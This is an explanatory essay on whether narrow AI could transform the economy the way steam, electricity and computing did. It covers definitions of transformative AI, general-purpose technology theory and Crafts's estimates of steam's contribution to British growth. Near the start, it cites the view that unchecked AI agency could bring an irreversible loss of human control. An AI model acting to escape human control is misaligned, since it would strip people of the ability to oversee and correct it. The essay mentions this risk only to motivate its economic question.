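# Steam, electricity and computing as precedents for economic transformation by narrow AI

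## What transformation without a general agent means

Steam engines, electric motors and digital computers are the usual examples of machines that changed whole economies, and each did one narrow kind of thing. A steam engine turned heat into motion. It could not plan or learn, so people decided where to put it, what to connect to its shaft and what to do with the coal or cloth it helped produce. Yet the economies that grew up around steam engines were unlike any before them. Economists call such an invention a general-purpose technology, meaning that many industries use it, it keeps improving, and it makes further invention in those industries more rewarding.

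The leading AI companies are increasingly trying to build general agents, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe as able to plan, act and pursue goals on their own across almost all the tasks that people can perform. A general agent is a single system that can do most kinds of work, while narrow AI performs one task, or a limited family of tasks, and relies on people or other systems for the rest. Could narrow AI change the world economy as much as the industrial revolution did, without general agents?

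Whether growth on a historic scale requires AI agents matters because Bengio and colleagues trace dangers as grave as an irreversible loss of human control to unchecked agency in AI. If it does not, those dangers could be avoided without giving up the growth. Many economists now take the prospect of growth on this scale seriously. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, including sixteen Nobel laureates by Fortune's (2026) count, signed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which warns that AI could drive a transformation larger than the industrial revolution in far less time.

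### What counts as transformative

The term "transformative AI" defines a technology by what it does to the world. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it for AI that brings about a change comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves plenty of room for judgement, he added a more detailed definition with three criteria, any one of which is enough:

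- The AI could fulfil every necessary function of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a change.
- The AI could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- An AI technology is itself the main driver of the change. Karnofsky's examples are surveillance and autonomous weapons.

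The first criterion uses "could" literally. Karnofsky thought human scientists might well keep working alongside such systems, and that together they might make faster progress.

He also wrote that AI could qualify while lacking many human abilities, because its impact might come from a fairly small number of domains where it outperformed people. One of his examples is a system that speeds up a few highly important areas of science but is of little use elsewhere. Another is a leap in surveillance once machines take over interpreting large amounts of data, though he was unsure whether that change would be big enough to count.

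The detailed criteria are harder for narrow AI to meet than these remarks suggest. The first requires AI that can do everything a scientist does, and the second requires AI that can do most of the world's paid work, both without help. An AI that, like the steam engine, did one operation while people did the work around it would fail both. It would have to qualify as the main driver in its own right or meet the short definition directly. Karnofsky allows for the latter, since he says neither definition strictly implies the other.

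Some economists use the term differently. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reserve it for AI that makes capital (machines, buildings, software) a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. By that definition, a tool that still needed people to work with it would not be transformative, however much it raised living standards. The definition does not require a single general agent, however, because many narrow systems might together cover nearly all work. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, stay closer to Karnofsky, defining transformative AI by its outcomes and artificial general intelligence by the technology. A definition of transformative AI that required human-level breadth would assume an answer to the question of how broad the AI must be.

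*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) proposes three levels of transformation, all practically irreversible. Narrowly transformative AI would permanently change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI would change most important parts of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Radically transformative AI would change the long-run measures of human progress, as only the agricultural and industrial revolutions have done. Karnofsky's "transformative" corresponds to the radical level, and people often confuse the two usages. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation for which Karnofsky wrote his definition, later complained in a note that most people misread it by associating it with the "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually denotes something much smaller.

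### Many uses, broad ability, pursuit of goals

The word "general" is ambiguous because it covers three properties that need not occur together. A technology may have many uses across industries. It may have broad ability, meaning that the same system can itself carry out many kinds of task. It may also pursue goals independently, choosing its own steps towards a result and adjusting when one fails.

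Common definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) combine autonomy with breadth. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, quotes OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR also quotes a 1997 definition that requires human-level reasoning usable in nearly any industrial or military operation but does not mention autonomy.

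Four machines show how far the properties can separate.

| | Many uses | Broad ability | Pursues goals on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Yes: pumps, mills, railways, ships | No: it supplies motion | No: a governor can hold its speed steady, and that is all |
| Spreadsheet | Yes: accounts, payrolls, timetables, laboratory data | Limited: calculations that a user has laid out | No |
| Protein-structure predictor | Few: mostly biology and drug research | No: it goes from a protein's sequence to its shape | No |
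| Current AI agent | Yes | Wide for work on a computer, slight for physical work | Yes, over many steps, usually within a task that a person has set |

Spreadsheets have an enormous range of uses because their users supply both the content, such as accounts or a timetable, and the purpose. The steam engine likewise had many uses because other people attached pumps and looms to it.

The protein-structure predictor scores lowest in the table, but it is still an important invention. Trammell and Korinek cite the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which Demis Hassabis shared for such a system, as a sign that AI is already accelerating research. A machine with one ability and few direct uses can matter a great deal if many other discoveries build on its results.

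Current agents are hard to classify as narrow or general. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recall in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that in 2019 economists writing about AI mainly had in mind narrow systems, each good at a specific task. Since then, language models and agents have appeared that can assist or replace people across many professional fields. These systems are very different from a steam engine, but they are not fully general agents either, since much of the world's work is physical and robotics has advanced more slowly than software. Whether an agent counts as "general" is therefore a matter of degree, and the answer can change from one year's models to the next.

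*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists three separate reasons to expect AI to transform the economy: its use throughout the economy, its direct substitution for mental work, and its capacity to act without human intervention. It adds the possibility that AI will improve itself. AI shares only the first of these properties with the steam engine, electricity and the printing press. The history of such technologies is therefore good evidence about the effects of widespread use, but much weaker evidence about the effects of autonomous action, since none of them could act autonomously.

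### Two yardsticks for the industrial revolution

"As large as the industrial revolution" can mean at least two measurable things. One is a lasting rise in the rate of economic growth. World growth accelerated when industrialisation began. Trammell and Korinek point out that output per person in the leading economies has since grown at a roughly constant long-run rate, with technology contributing about 2 per cent a year. A comparable event would move growth to a new, higher rate. The threshold for that rate is a matter of choice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report one proposal that sets it at 30 per cent a year or more, about ten times the average of the industrial age. At 30 per cent, an economy doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3 per cent.

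A later paper by the same three economists, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), suggests a lower threshold of three to five times the usual growth of total factor productivity, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Much of the historical evidence is also measured in total factor productivity.

Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined. It stays the same if a mill increases its weavers, looms and cloth output in the same proportion, but rises if the same weavers and looms produce more cloth. For a whole country, economists estimate its growth by a method called growth accounting. They weight the growth of labour and of each kind of capital by its share of national income, then subtract the total from output growth. The remainder is growth in total factor productivity.

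Suppose output rises 3 per cent in a year when hours worked rise 1 per cent and capital rises 3 per cent, and wages make up two thirds of income. Labour then accounts for two thirds of a percentage point of the growth and capital for one point. The remaining one and a third points are total factor productivity growth. Because it is calculated as a remainder, it includes the effects of better methods and organisation as well as any errors in measuring the other quantities.

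A new technology can therefore raise growth while barely touching this leftover, because the machines that embody it count as capital. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, finds a similar pattern in recent American data. Capital deepening (more or better equipment per hour worked) added about 0.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in 2010–2019 and about 0.9 points a year from 2023. The contribution of workers' skills and experience rose from about 0.2 to 0.4 points, and total factor productivity improved only modestly. Sytsma does not claim that AI caused the difference.

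A threshold based on total factor productivity excludes growth that comes only from a building boom, but it could also miss a real transformation. In the models that Trammell and Korinek review, machines that can replace workers and build more machines raise growth dramatically through capital accumulation alone, even if the technology then stops improving. Growth accounting would attribute most of that growth to capital rather than productivity.

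The other yardstick is how much people's circumstances eventually changed, regardless of the speed of growth. *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, a 2017 essay by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, uses estimates by the economist Brad DeLong to put world output per person at between about 90 and 200 dollars a year from ancient times to 1800, in 1990 prices adjusted for differences in the cost of living. Output per person reached 300 dollars by 1850, 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000, roughly 33 times the top of the pre-1800 range.

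Other measures changed sharply at about the same time. Average life expectancy may have changed by about five years over the whole pre-industrial period, and then rose by about 36. By comparison, Muehlhauser notes that a universal cure for cancer would add an estimated 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States. Energy use per person, military capacity and the share of people living in democracies rose steeply after 1800, and extreme poverty, which had once affected nearly everyone, declined. Muehlhauser assumes that the industrial revolution caused these changes, but he calls the assumption plausibly wrong and certainly hard to prove.

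A 33-fold rise over 200 years needs average growth of only about 1.75 per cent a year. Most of the rise came from steady compounding, which is why the yardsticks give different results. Electrification and computing both fall within the era of roughly constant growth, so neither seems to have raised the long-run rate permanently, although both were among the technologies that kept growth going. A narrow technology that held growth in output per person at 2 per cent a year for another century would make people about seven times richer but would fail the first test, because the growth rate would not have risen.

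The yardsticks also differ in timing. The large gains came decades after the British industrial revolution, which historians usually date to about 1760–1830. The note from Open Philanthropy suggests that the eventual outcome may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, when hardly any of it had happened yet. Anyone applying the second yardstick to AI may have to wait a long time for a result.

Neither measure is fully reliable. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) plots world output against the time it takes to double, and finds the industrial revolution almost exactly on a much older accelerating trend. That would make it less of a break than the first measure assumes, though AI Impacts calls its own analysis very crude. Trammell, writing alone, argues that measured output and actual prosperity can diverge, and that an economy with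 self-replicating robots might have explosive growth in either one without the other.

### The argument from precedent

With the terms in place, the case for transformation by narrow AI is short.

1. Steam engines, electric motors and computers were narrow machines: none had broad ability of its own and none pursued goals.
2. These machines transformed economies.
3. Narrow AI can work in the same way, with people and other systems supplying what it lacks.
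4. Therefore a general agent is not necessary for AI to transform the economy.

The conclusion is only that narrow AI could transform the economy without a general agent. Someone can accept this and still expect general agents to arrive first or to transform the economy faster. The first premise, that steam, electricity and computing were narrow, is fairly safe as long as "narrow" refers to ability and the pursuit of goals. It does not hold for the number of uses, since these technologies had about as many uses as any technology has.

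The second premise is disputed. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find historical technologies that match their two lower levels but none that match the radical one. They see no clear evidence that any single technology has produced such a change alone. Clusters of technologies, perhaps interacting with other social factors, seem to have done so, though elsewhere in the paper they allow that steam power at least started the industrial revolution. Crawford (2022) criticizes accounts of the period for focusing on steam and coal and overlooking broader and longer trends. *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?* describes the view of gradualist historians that the famous early machines mattered at first in only a few tiny sectors and that British growth picked up slowly. Muehlhauser mentions that Heron built a working steam engine in the ancient Greco-Roman world and no industrial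 revolution followed, presumably because other conditions were missing.

These doubts affect how large a change the argument supports. If "transformed" in the second premise means what electricity did, then the argument shows only that narrow AI could do something on the scale of electricity. That would be an enormous change, but a smaller one than Karnofsky meant. Ben Garfinkel puts the technologies behind the very largest transitions in a separate category of "revolutionary" technologies. On the other hand, if an industrial revolution requires a cluster of technologies, AI may be better placed to produce one than steam was. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe that AI is arguably a method that yields many technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robotic learning.

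There are two kinds of objection to the third premise. Agrawal and colleagues summarise work by the economist Ben Jones on research and development, in which physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption limit the pace of innovation even when machine intelligence is unlimited. Jones concludes that covering a broad range of tasks matters more than superhuman skill at a few. This is a strong objection to the hope that a few brilliant narrow systems would be enough, but a weaker objection to the idea that a large number of them working together would be. Eric Drexler developed that idea in his proposal for AI services, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone accept it as one plausible route to their radical level.

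The opposite objection is that these precedents may understate AI's economic effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the view that slow-spreading technologies are a poor guide to systems that can actively speed up their own integration into the economy. A steam engine could not help a mill owner redesign the mill. But a system that could find its own uses, plan how to reorganise work around itself and carry out those changes would have much of the broad ability and independent pursuit of goals that narrow AI, by definition, lacks.

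## How one narrow function spreads through many industries

The people who bought steam engines had to invent uses for them. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies* (1992) builds on this division of labour an economic theory that explains how a machine that does only one thing can affect most of an economy. One industry improves a basic technology, many others find uses for it, and progress on either side makes further work more worthwhile for the other.

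A machine's generic function is the one operation it performs for all its users. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg take the generic function of the steam engine, and later of the electric motor, to be continuous rotary motion (a shaft that keeps turning), and that of electronics to be binary logic (the switching of circuits between two states). Neither function looked universal at first. People sewed, polished and cut by hand, and it wasn't obvious that a turning shaft could do those jobs. When engineers invented the integrated circuit, accounting already looked like computing, but mixing fuel and air in a car engine did not.

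The technology spreads through a loop:

1. Suppliers learn to perform the generic function better or more cheaply.
2. Costs fall in the industries that already use it, and other industries find it worth buying for the first time.
3. Users gain more from complementary invention, meaning the new products, processes and ways of working that they must devise before the technology pays off.
4. Their inventions increase demand for the technology, so suppliers have more reason to improve it again.

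The third step separates a general-purpose technology from an ordinary input that gets cheaper. If the price of salt halved, food companies would save money but would have little new to invent. When electric power became cheaper, manufacturers saved on energy and could also redesign their factories. Electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing around 1900 and more than 80 per cent by 1930.

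### One standard part in place of many special ones

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg illustrate the spread of binary logic with a passage from a 1975 electronics textbook by Thomas Blakeslee. A mechanical clock uses gears to slow a fast motion to the pace of its hands. Gears vary in size and number of teeth, so different clocks need different gears, and no manufacturer can sell one standard gear in huge numbers. A digital clock does the same job with flip-flops, small circuits that each halve the rate of the pulses they receive. The crystal in a quartz watch typically vibrates 32,768 times a second, which is two to the fifteenth power, so a chain of fifteen identical flip-flops turns its signal into one pulse a second. The same flip-flops work in a computer or a tape drive.

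In many machines, logic circuits are a wasteful replacement for mechanical parts, because they need far more components and steps to do the same thing. They replaced those parts anyway because manufacturers could make identical components in enormous volumes. Production experience, scientific advances and heavy spending on research then drove the price down until the waste no longer mattered. A kilobit of computer memory cost more than four dollars in the early 1970s and less than one cent by the early 1990s. Transistors first went into hearing aids, soon afterwards into radios, and then into televisions and computers.

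A narrow function can therefore spread without being the ideal tool for any particular job. It has to be cheap, and someone has to break the job into steps it can perform.

### Why separate firms invent too little

The loop can run more slowly than it should. To show why, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg use a one-period model in which a supplier chooses the quality of its technology, *z*, and each user industry chooses its own level of invention, *t*. For example, *z* might be the speed of a microprocessor and *t* how much computer makers do with that speed. Each side's research costs rise steeply with the level it chooses, and each takes the other's choice as given.

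The central assumption is that improving the technology's quality makes extra invention more valuable to the user. If *G* is the user's gain before research costs, *z* is the technology's quality and *t* is the user's level of invention, then ∂²*G*/∂*z*∂*t* > 0. The user's best choice of *t* therefore rises with *z*. Users who invent more also want more of the technology, so the supplier's best choice of *z* rises with *t*. The number of industries that find the technology worth using grows as its quality rises and shrinks as its price rises.

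A simple case with made-up numbers shows what goes wrong. Suppose one supplier and one user industry together produce a gain of *z* + *t* + *zt*/2, where the last term is the extra value that comes from each side building on the other's work. They split the gain equally, while the supplier pays research costs of *z*² and the user pays *t*². The supplier then maximises

½(*z* + *t* + *zt*/2) − *z*²

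which gives *z* = 1/4 + *t*/8. By the same reasoning, the user chooses *t* = 1/4 + *z*/8. Both conditions hold when *z* and *t* equal 2/7, or about 0.29.

If the two sides instead maximised their total gain after costs, *z* + *t* + *zt*/2 − *z*² − *t*², each would choose 2/3. Their combined net gain would be 0.67 rather than 0.45, so by acting separately they lose about a third of the possible gain.

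Part of the loss arises because each side pays the whole cost of its research but receives only half of the gain. Without the *zt*/2 term, this would reduce each side's choice from 0.5 to 0.25. The term widens the gap because when the supplier invests less, the user has less to build on and invests less too, which gives the supplier even less reason to invest.

Changing the split does not solve the problem. If the supplier took everything, the user would invent nothing, the supplier would choose 0.5, and the combined net gain would fall to 0.25. In the full model, the price of the technology determines the split. If the price equals the cost of production, users keep the full return on their inventions, but the supplier earns nothing for its research. If the supplier could charge each customer the most that customer would pay, it would have the right incentive, but customers would have no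 reason to invent. Breaking up a monopoly supplier would therefore not be enough.

The proof has to assume, roughly, that the supplier's share of the gains does not grow as quality improves. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg consider this more plausible than the reverse. Their model can settle at several levels of invention, and they compare the ideal with the highest of these, which is the comparison most favorable to the market.

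User industries also affect one another. If a second industry, identical to the first, starts buying the technology in the example on the same terms, the supplier earns a return from both industries on each improvement, so the supplier raises *z* from 0.29 to 0.58. The first industry responds by raising *t* to 0.32, and its net gain grows by about three quarters, although it did nothing to bring in the second industry. Every industry benefits when others adopt the technology and invent with it, but none has a reason to pay for that benefit.

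One large buyer can sometimes start the loop. In the 1950s and 1960s, the United States Defense Department would pay for electronic components far more advanced than manufacturers could then make, and it shared the risk by guaranteeing purchases. The Bell telephone system and IBM played a similar role as private customers. In the nineteenth century, railways and steamships needed stronger steel, and other industries then benefited from the better materials. Binding contracts between suppliers and users would also help, but each industry would prefer that others arrange them.

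Timing causes further losses. In a second model, the two sides take turns, each developing a new generation in response to the other's latest one. The better they can forecast each other's plans, the larger each step is and the higher the level of technology they eventually reach. If they cannot forecast at all, each acts as though the other will make no further improvements. In 1992, computer makers knew that Intel's next processor was due late that year, with about two million transistors. They could start designing around it, but they needed the chip itself to finish. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that both sides will innovate "too little, too late" where firms deal with each other only through ordinary market sales.

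Their models cover only one technology and its users, and the extension to national growth rests on informal reasoning. The theory shows how a narrow function could have very large effects, but the size of those effects has to be measured.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

Later economists disagreed about which technologies fit the theory. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, review the dispute and propose six characteristics that a general-purpose technology must have:

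- **Supporting technologies.** It develops together with a cluster of technologies that support it, and they improve one another. Engineers use computers to design the chips that go into better computers.
- **Inventions it makes possible.** It allows many further inventions that are not part of it, as electricity allowed the electronic computer.
- **Wider change.** Some of those inventions transform economic, social or political life. Digital technology led to social media, which changed how politics works.
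- **No close substitutes.** Most of its applications would not work without it.
- **Wide application.** It has many uses, or it has a single use that most of the economy shares, as railways did.
- **Crude beginnings.** It starts out primitive, often with few uses, and develops. The electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but no exact date marks the change.

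The list leaves out the generic function. Bekar and colleagues accept that general-purpose technologies often have one, but many lesser technologies do too, and economists can argue endlessly about what the function is. Historians have criticised the choice of rotary motion as steam's generic function. Early steam engines produced a back-and-forth motion, and people had known for centuries how to convert that into rotation. Perhaps it mattered more that steam supplied power almost anywhere, while a water wheel needed a river. The generic function helps to explain how a narrow machine spreads, but it is a poor test of which machines are general-purpose technologies.

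The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that "general-purpose technology" is a useful category. He notes that the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds, had a single purpose but arguably a large effect on productivity, while the felt-tip pen has many purposes but hardly any effect. Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen fails their fourth test, because other pens and pencils can do nearly everything it does. They say the cotton gin is consistent with the theory, which does not limit large effects to general-purpose technologies. They add that economists often divide a continuous range into classes, such as monopolies and competitive industries, and that some cases will always fall near the boundary.

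The answer about the pen depends heavily on the absence of close substitutes, which is hard to judge for a young technology because it usually competes with whatever it later replaces. Bekar and colleagues note that steam competed with water wheels, and electricity with steam. The test works well for electricity today, since computers and radios cannot run without it.

In their answer about the cotton gin, they concede that whether a technology is general-purpose is a separate question from how large its effect is. Bekar and colleagues count lasers as a general-purpose technology, and astronomers, shops and hospitals all use them, yet lasers fitted into the existing economy without disrupting it. Proving that AI is a general-purpose technology would therefore not prove that it will be transformative AI.

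In a 2004 study of patents, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas concluded that even electricity did not meet the usual criteria for a general-purpose technology, because later patents cited electrical inventions across a narrower range of fields than they cited some other inventions, notably chemical ones. Bekar and colleagues object that inventors seldom cite electricity when they patent a television or a computer, although neither would work without it, and that much of the redesign of factories went unpatented. Their defence of electricity is convincing, but they also argue that missing evidence can almost never prove that a technology is not general-purpose. If so, economists can apply the label more easily than they can withdraw it, which is a reason for caution with a technology as young as AI.

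### Why a slump or surge need not follow

Some economists expected a new general-purpose technology to bring first a slump in growth and later a surge. In the 1980s computers were improving quickly while measured productivity was not, and in the late 1990s theorists including Elhanan Helpman, Manuel Trajtenberg, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built models to explain such a delay. The usual reasoning is that firms must move people and money out of production while they develop what the new technology needs, and they collect the gains afterwards.

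Bekar and colleagues argue that this pattern comes from unrealistic assumptions. The early models allow only one general-purpose technology at a time, so the whole economy's performance depends on it. They also assume that everyone recognises the technology when it arrives and can predict its value over its entire life. In reality, several general-purpose technologies coexist at different stages of development, and nobody knows at first which inventions will become general-purpose.

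A 2011 model by Carlaw and Lipsey drops these assumptions. In its simulations, the arrival of a general-purpose technology has no consistent connection with faster or slower growth. A visible slump or surge can occur when several technologies arrive together or when one is unusually powerful, as electricity probably was, but more often their effects cancel out in the national figures. But if new general-purpose technologies stop arriving, improvements to the old ones gradually run out and growth eventually stops.

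A technology can keep growth going without speeding it up. As an economy accumulates machines of the same kind, each additional machine adds less to output, but new technology counteracts that decline. The return on capital can rise, stay level or fall, depending on how fast technology improves compared with how fast the stock of machines grows. In all three cases, output is higher than the same investment would have produced without new technology.

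Carlaw and Lipsey are also two of the three reviewers, and simulations largely reflect what their designers put in. Still, the historical record is mixed, much as their model predicts. Railways, iron steamships, lasers and biotechnology did not clearly bring a slump followed by a surge, and economists disagree about electricity. A steady growth rate after AI arrives would therefore not show that AI was unimportant.

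### Whether AI belongs to the class

The best-known candidate for a generic function of AI is prediction. In *Economic Policy for Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) describe machine learning, in which computers learn from examples, as a fall in the price of prediction once quality is taken into account. They define prediction as using information one has to generate information one does not have. For instance, a system that has learned from labelled photographs can predict which name goes with a new face. Because every decision depends on some prediction, they expect machine learning to spread as steam, electrification and the internet did.

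The proposal fits Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory well. Just as engineers came to treat fuel mixing as a computing problem, businesses can treat translation or medical diagnosis as a prediction problem once the price of prediction falls far enough. But the definition of prediction is so broad that it covers almost any processing of information, so the old argument about steam can start again. A language model predicts the next piece of text, while its user may be paying for a finished computer program, and either could count as the function.

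Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024), in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, put more weight on what makes each technology distinct. Adoption depends on a technology's particular benefit, such as a new source of power from steam or easier communication from the internet, as well as on the cost of complementary invention. In their 2018 paper, they argue that past general-purpose technologies are a useful guide if machine learning needs many other advances before it can be widely applied, but probably a poor one if artificial general intelligence is close.

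Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, reject the classification. They accept that AI has many uses but deny that its use is widespread. In a United States Census Bureau survey covering 2017, fewer than 3 per cent of firms were using or testing machine learning, and the figures for other AI technologies were no higher. They also argue that AI has close substitutes, because firms can usually go back to older software or to people. Users caused most of the delays with earlier technologies because they had to reorganise their work, but Vannuccini and Prytkova think that most delays with AI come from producers, who run short of data, hardware and skills.

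Their deepest objection is to the theory's picture of a single supplier whose improvements spread to many users. AI depends on algorithms, computing power and data, which come from different industries, and users need them developed in different ways. Makers of driverless cars need accurate algorithms and chips that use little energy. Drug companies need algorithms whose results they can explain, and medical data that privacy rules may prevent them from using.

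Vannuccini and Prytkova therefore see AI as a large technical system, a concept that the historian Thomas Hughes and others developed for networks such as railways, telephones and electricity supply. Powerful organisations, which Hughes called system builders, extend the network and hold it together. A part that develops more slowly than the others, known as a reverse salient, holds up the rest and attracts inventors' attention. The load factor, average output as a share of the maximum, shows how fully people use the system's capacity. As the system grows, it gains momentum and becomes hard to redirect. For AI, the system builders include the largest technology companies, and a shortage of chips or data can be a reverse salient.

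The evidence on adoption has changed most since they wrote. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, compile newer figures and conclude that AI meets all three of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's criteria: it is widely used, keeps improving and spurs complementary inventions. The figures use different measures, so they do not form a single series.

| Who was using AI in the United States | When | Share |
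|---|---|---|
| Businesses with employees, to produce goods or services | September 2023 | 3.7% |
| Businesses with employees, to produce goods or services | October 2025 | 10% |
| Businesses with employees, for any business function | November 2025 | 17% |
| Businesses with employees, for any business function | October 2026 | 24% |
| Employed adults, using generative AI for their job | Second quarter of 2026 | 45% |

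By comparison, electric motors supplied only a tenth of factory power in 1904, eight years after the Niagara transmission line opened. Low use of AI in 2017 was therefore weak evidence against it, especially if general-purpose technologies start out crude. The new figures count users but do not measure how much they depend on AI. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) still describes adoption as low and concentrated in large, young firms that were already highly digital.

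The argument about substitutes is also weaker than it looks, because steam counts as a general-purpose technology even though the water wheel was a substitute for it. The argument that AI is a system challenges Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's simple picture of these technologies more than it challenges the category itself. Bekar and colleagues list a cluster of supporting technologies as the first characteristic of a general-purpose technology. Electricity is a standard example of both a general-purpose technology and a large technical system, and AI can also be both. Treating AI as a system still helps in judging how fast it will spread, because a better algorithm may achieve little until chips or data improve too.

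Recent assessments mostly favour counting generative AI as a general-purpose technology. An OECD working paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, finds early signs of all three of the original criteria but warns that productivity gains may take time. A Brookings study, *Generative AI at the crossroads*, reaches a similar conclusion and adds that generative AI makes research more efficient.

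Bresnahan, one of the theory's founders, is more reserved. In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024), where "GPT" means general-purpose technology, he observes that early commercial uses of AI were narrow but extremely profitable. He argues that AI needs further innovations before it can serve many industries in the same way. According to Castellacci, Bresnahan expects the bottleneck to be complementary invention by users rather than AI technology itself.

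Castellacci gives an example of such invention. In 2025 the consulting firm KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP and connected it to its own records of moving clients between software systems, including 200,000 pages of internal documents. KPMG's contribution was to choose which records the assistant should have; it did not train a new model. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about ninety minutes a day. Competitors who buy the same assistant cannot also buy KPMG's records.

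## How much growth steam, electricity and computing added

Using growth accounting, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam engines added only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity (output per worker) during the industrial revolution of about 1760–1830. He also compared steam with electricity and computing, using roughly the same measure.

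Ordinary growth accounting puts all productivity growth into one remainder. To isolate a single technology, Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used a version that economists had developed for computers:

growth of *Y*/*L* = *s*₁ × growth of *K*₁/*L* + *s*₂ × growth of *K*₂/*L* + *v*₁ × growth of *A*₁ + *v*₂ × growth of *A*₂

*Y* is output and *L* is labour. *K*₁ is the capital that embodies the new technology, such as steam engines, and *K*₂ is all other capital. The weights *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the shares of national income that each kind of capital earns. *A*₁ is total factor productivity in supplying the technology and *A*₂ is the same measure for the rest of the economy, while *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the ratios of each part's output to GDP. The new technology's contribution is the sum of the two terms with subscript 1. One measures the effect of having more of the machines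 per worker, and the other the effect of supplying their services more cheaply.

Between 1870 and 1910, steam horsepower per worker from stationary engines, which drove mills and mine pumps, grew by 3.9 per cent a year. Income from these engines was about 2.2 per cent of national income. Multiplying the two gives their contribution to growth, 0.09 percentage points a year.

The productivity term takes more work, and Crafts inferred it from costs. If wages and the prices of coal and machinery stay the same while a horsepower gets cheaper, users must be getting the same power from fewer inputs. The calculation runs as follows:

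1. In 1870, one horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire textile mill £7.9 a year in 1900 prices, counting coal, labour, interest and wear. By 1910 it cost £4.0.
2. The saving was £3.9 per horsepower. Multiplied by the 9.659 million horsepower that British users had installed by 1907, it comes to £37.7 million.
3. That was 1.84 per cent of GDP. Spread over forty years, it is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

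Stationary engines therefore contributed 0.14 points a year. Railways, which then ran entirely on steam, contributed another 0.07, for a total of 0.21.

The saving is probably too high, because users would not have bought nearly 10 million horsepower at the 1870 price. It is also calculated by applying one type of mill's costs to the whole country. But even doubling the saving would add only another 0.05 points.

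The table compares Crafts's estimates for steam with British growth as a whole. The national figures come from *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019). They measure labour productivity per hour, and their later periods (1830–56, 1856–73 and 1873–1913) differ slightly from those for steam.

| Per cent a year | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam | British labour productivity | British total factor productivity | British GDP |
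|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.9 |

Steam accounted for less than a tenth of British labour productivity growth before 1830 and about a fifth afterwards. Between 1830 and 1910, it raised output per worker by a total of about 22 per cent, while output per hour rose to about 2.8 times its starting level.

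A later review, *Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021), estimates that steam contributed 0.30 percentage points a year to growth in 1830–70 and 0.31 in 1870–1910. On those figures, steam's contribution did not fall after 1870, and its share of growth in the later period was nearer 30 per cent. The review also finds a slow start, with steam contributing 0.014 points a year over 1760–1830.

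### Why steam added so little before 1830

Steam horsepower per worker rose by 4.3 per cent a year between 1760 and 1800, faster than it did after 1870. But steam engines accounted for only about 0.1 per cent of national income, so this added about 0.004 percentage points a year to the growth of the whole economy. For the same reason, even a fast-growing new technology adds little to overall growth while it is still a tiny part of the economy.

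Steam engines in Britain supplied about 5,000 horsepower in 1760, 35,000 in 1800 and 160,000 in 1830. Water wheels also supplied 160,000 horsepower in 1830, so steam took about sixty years to catch up with water after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. By 1870 steam supplied about nine times as much power as water. Even then, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of the steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any.

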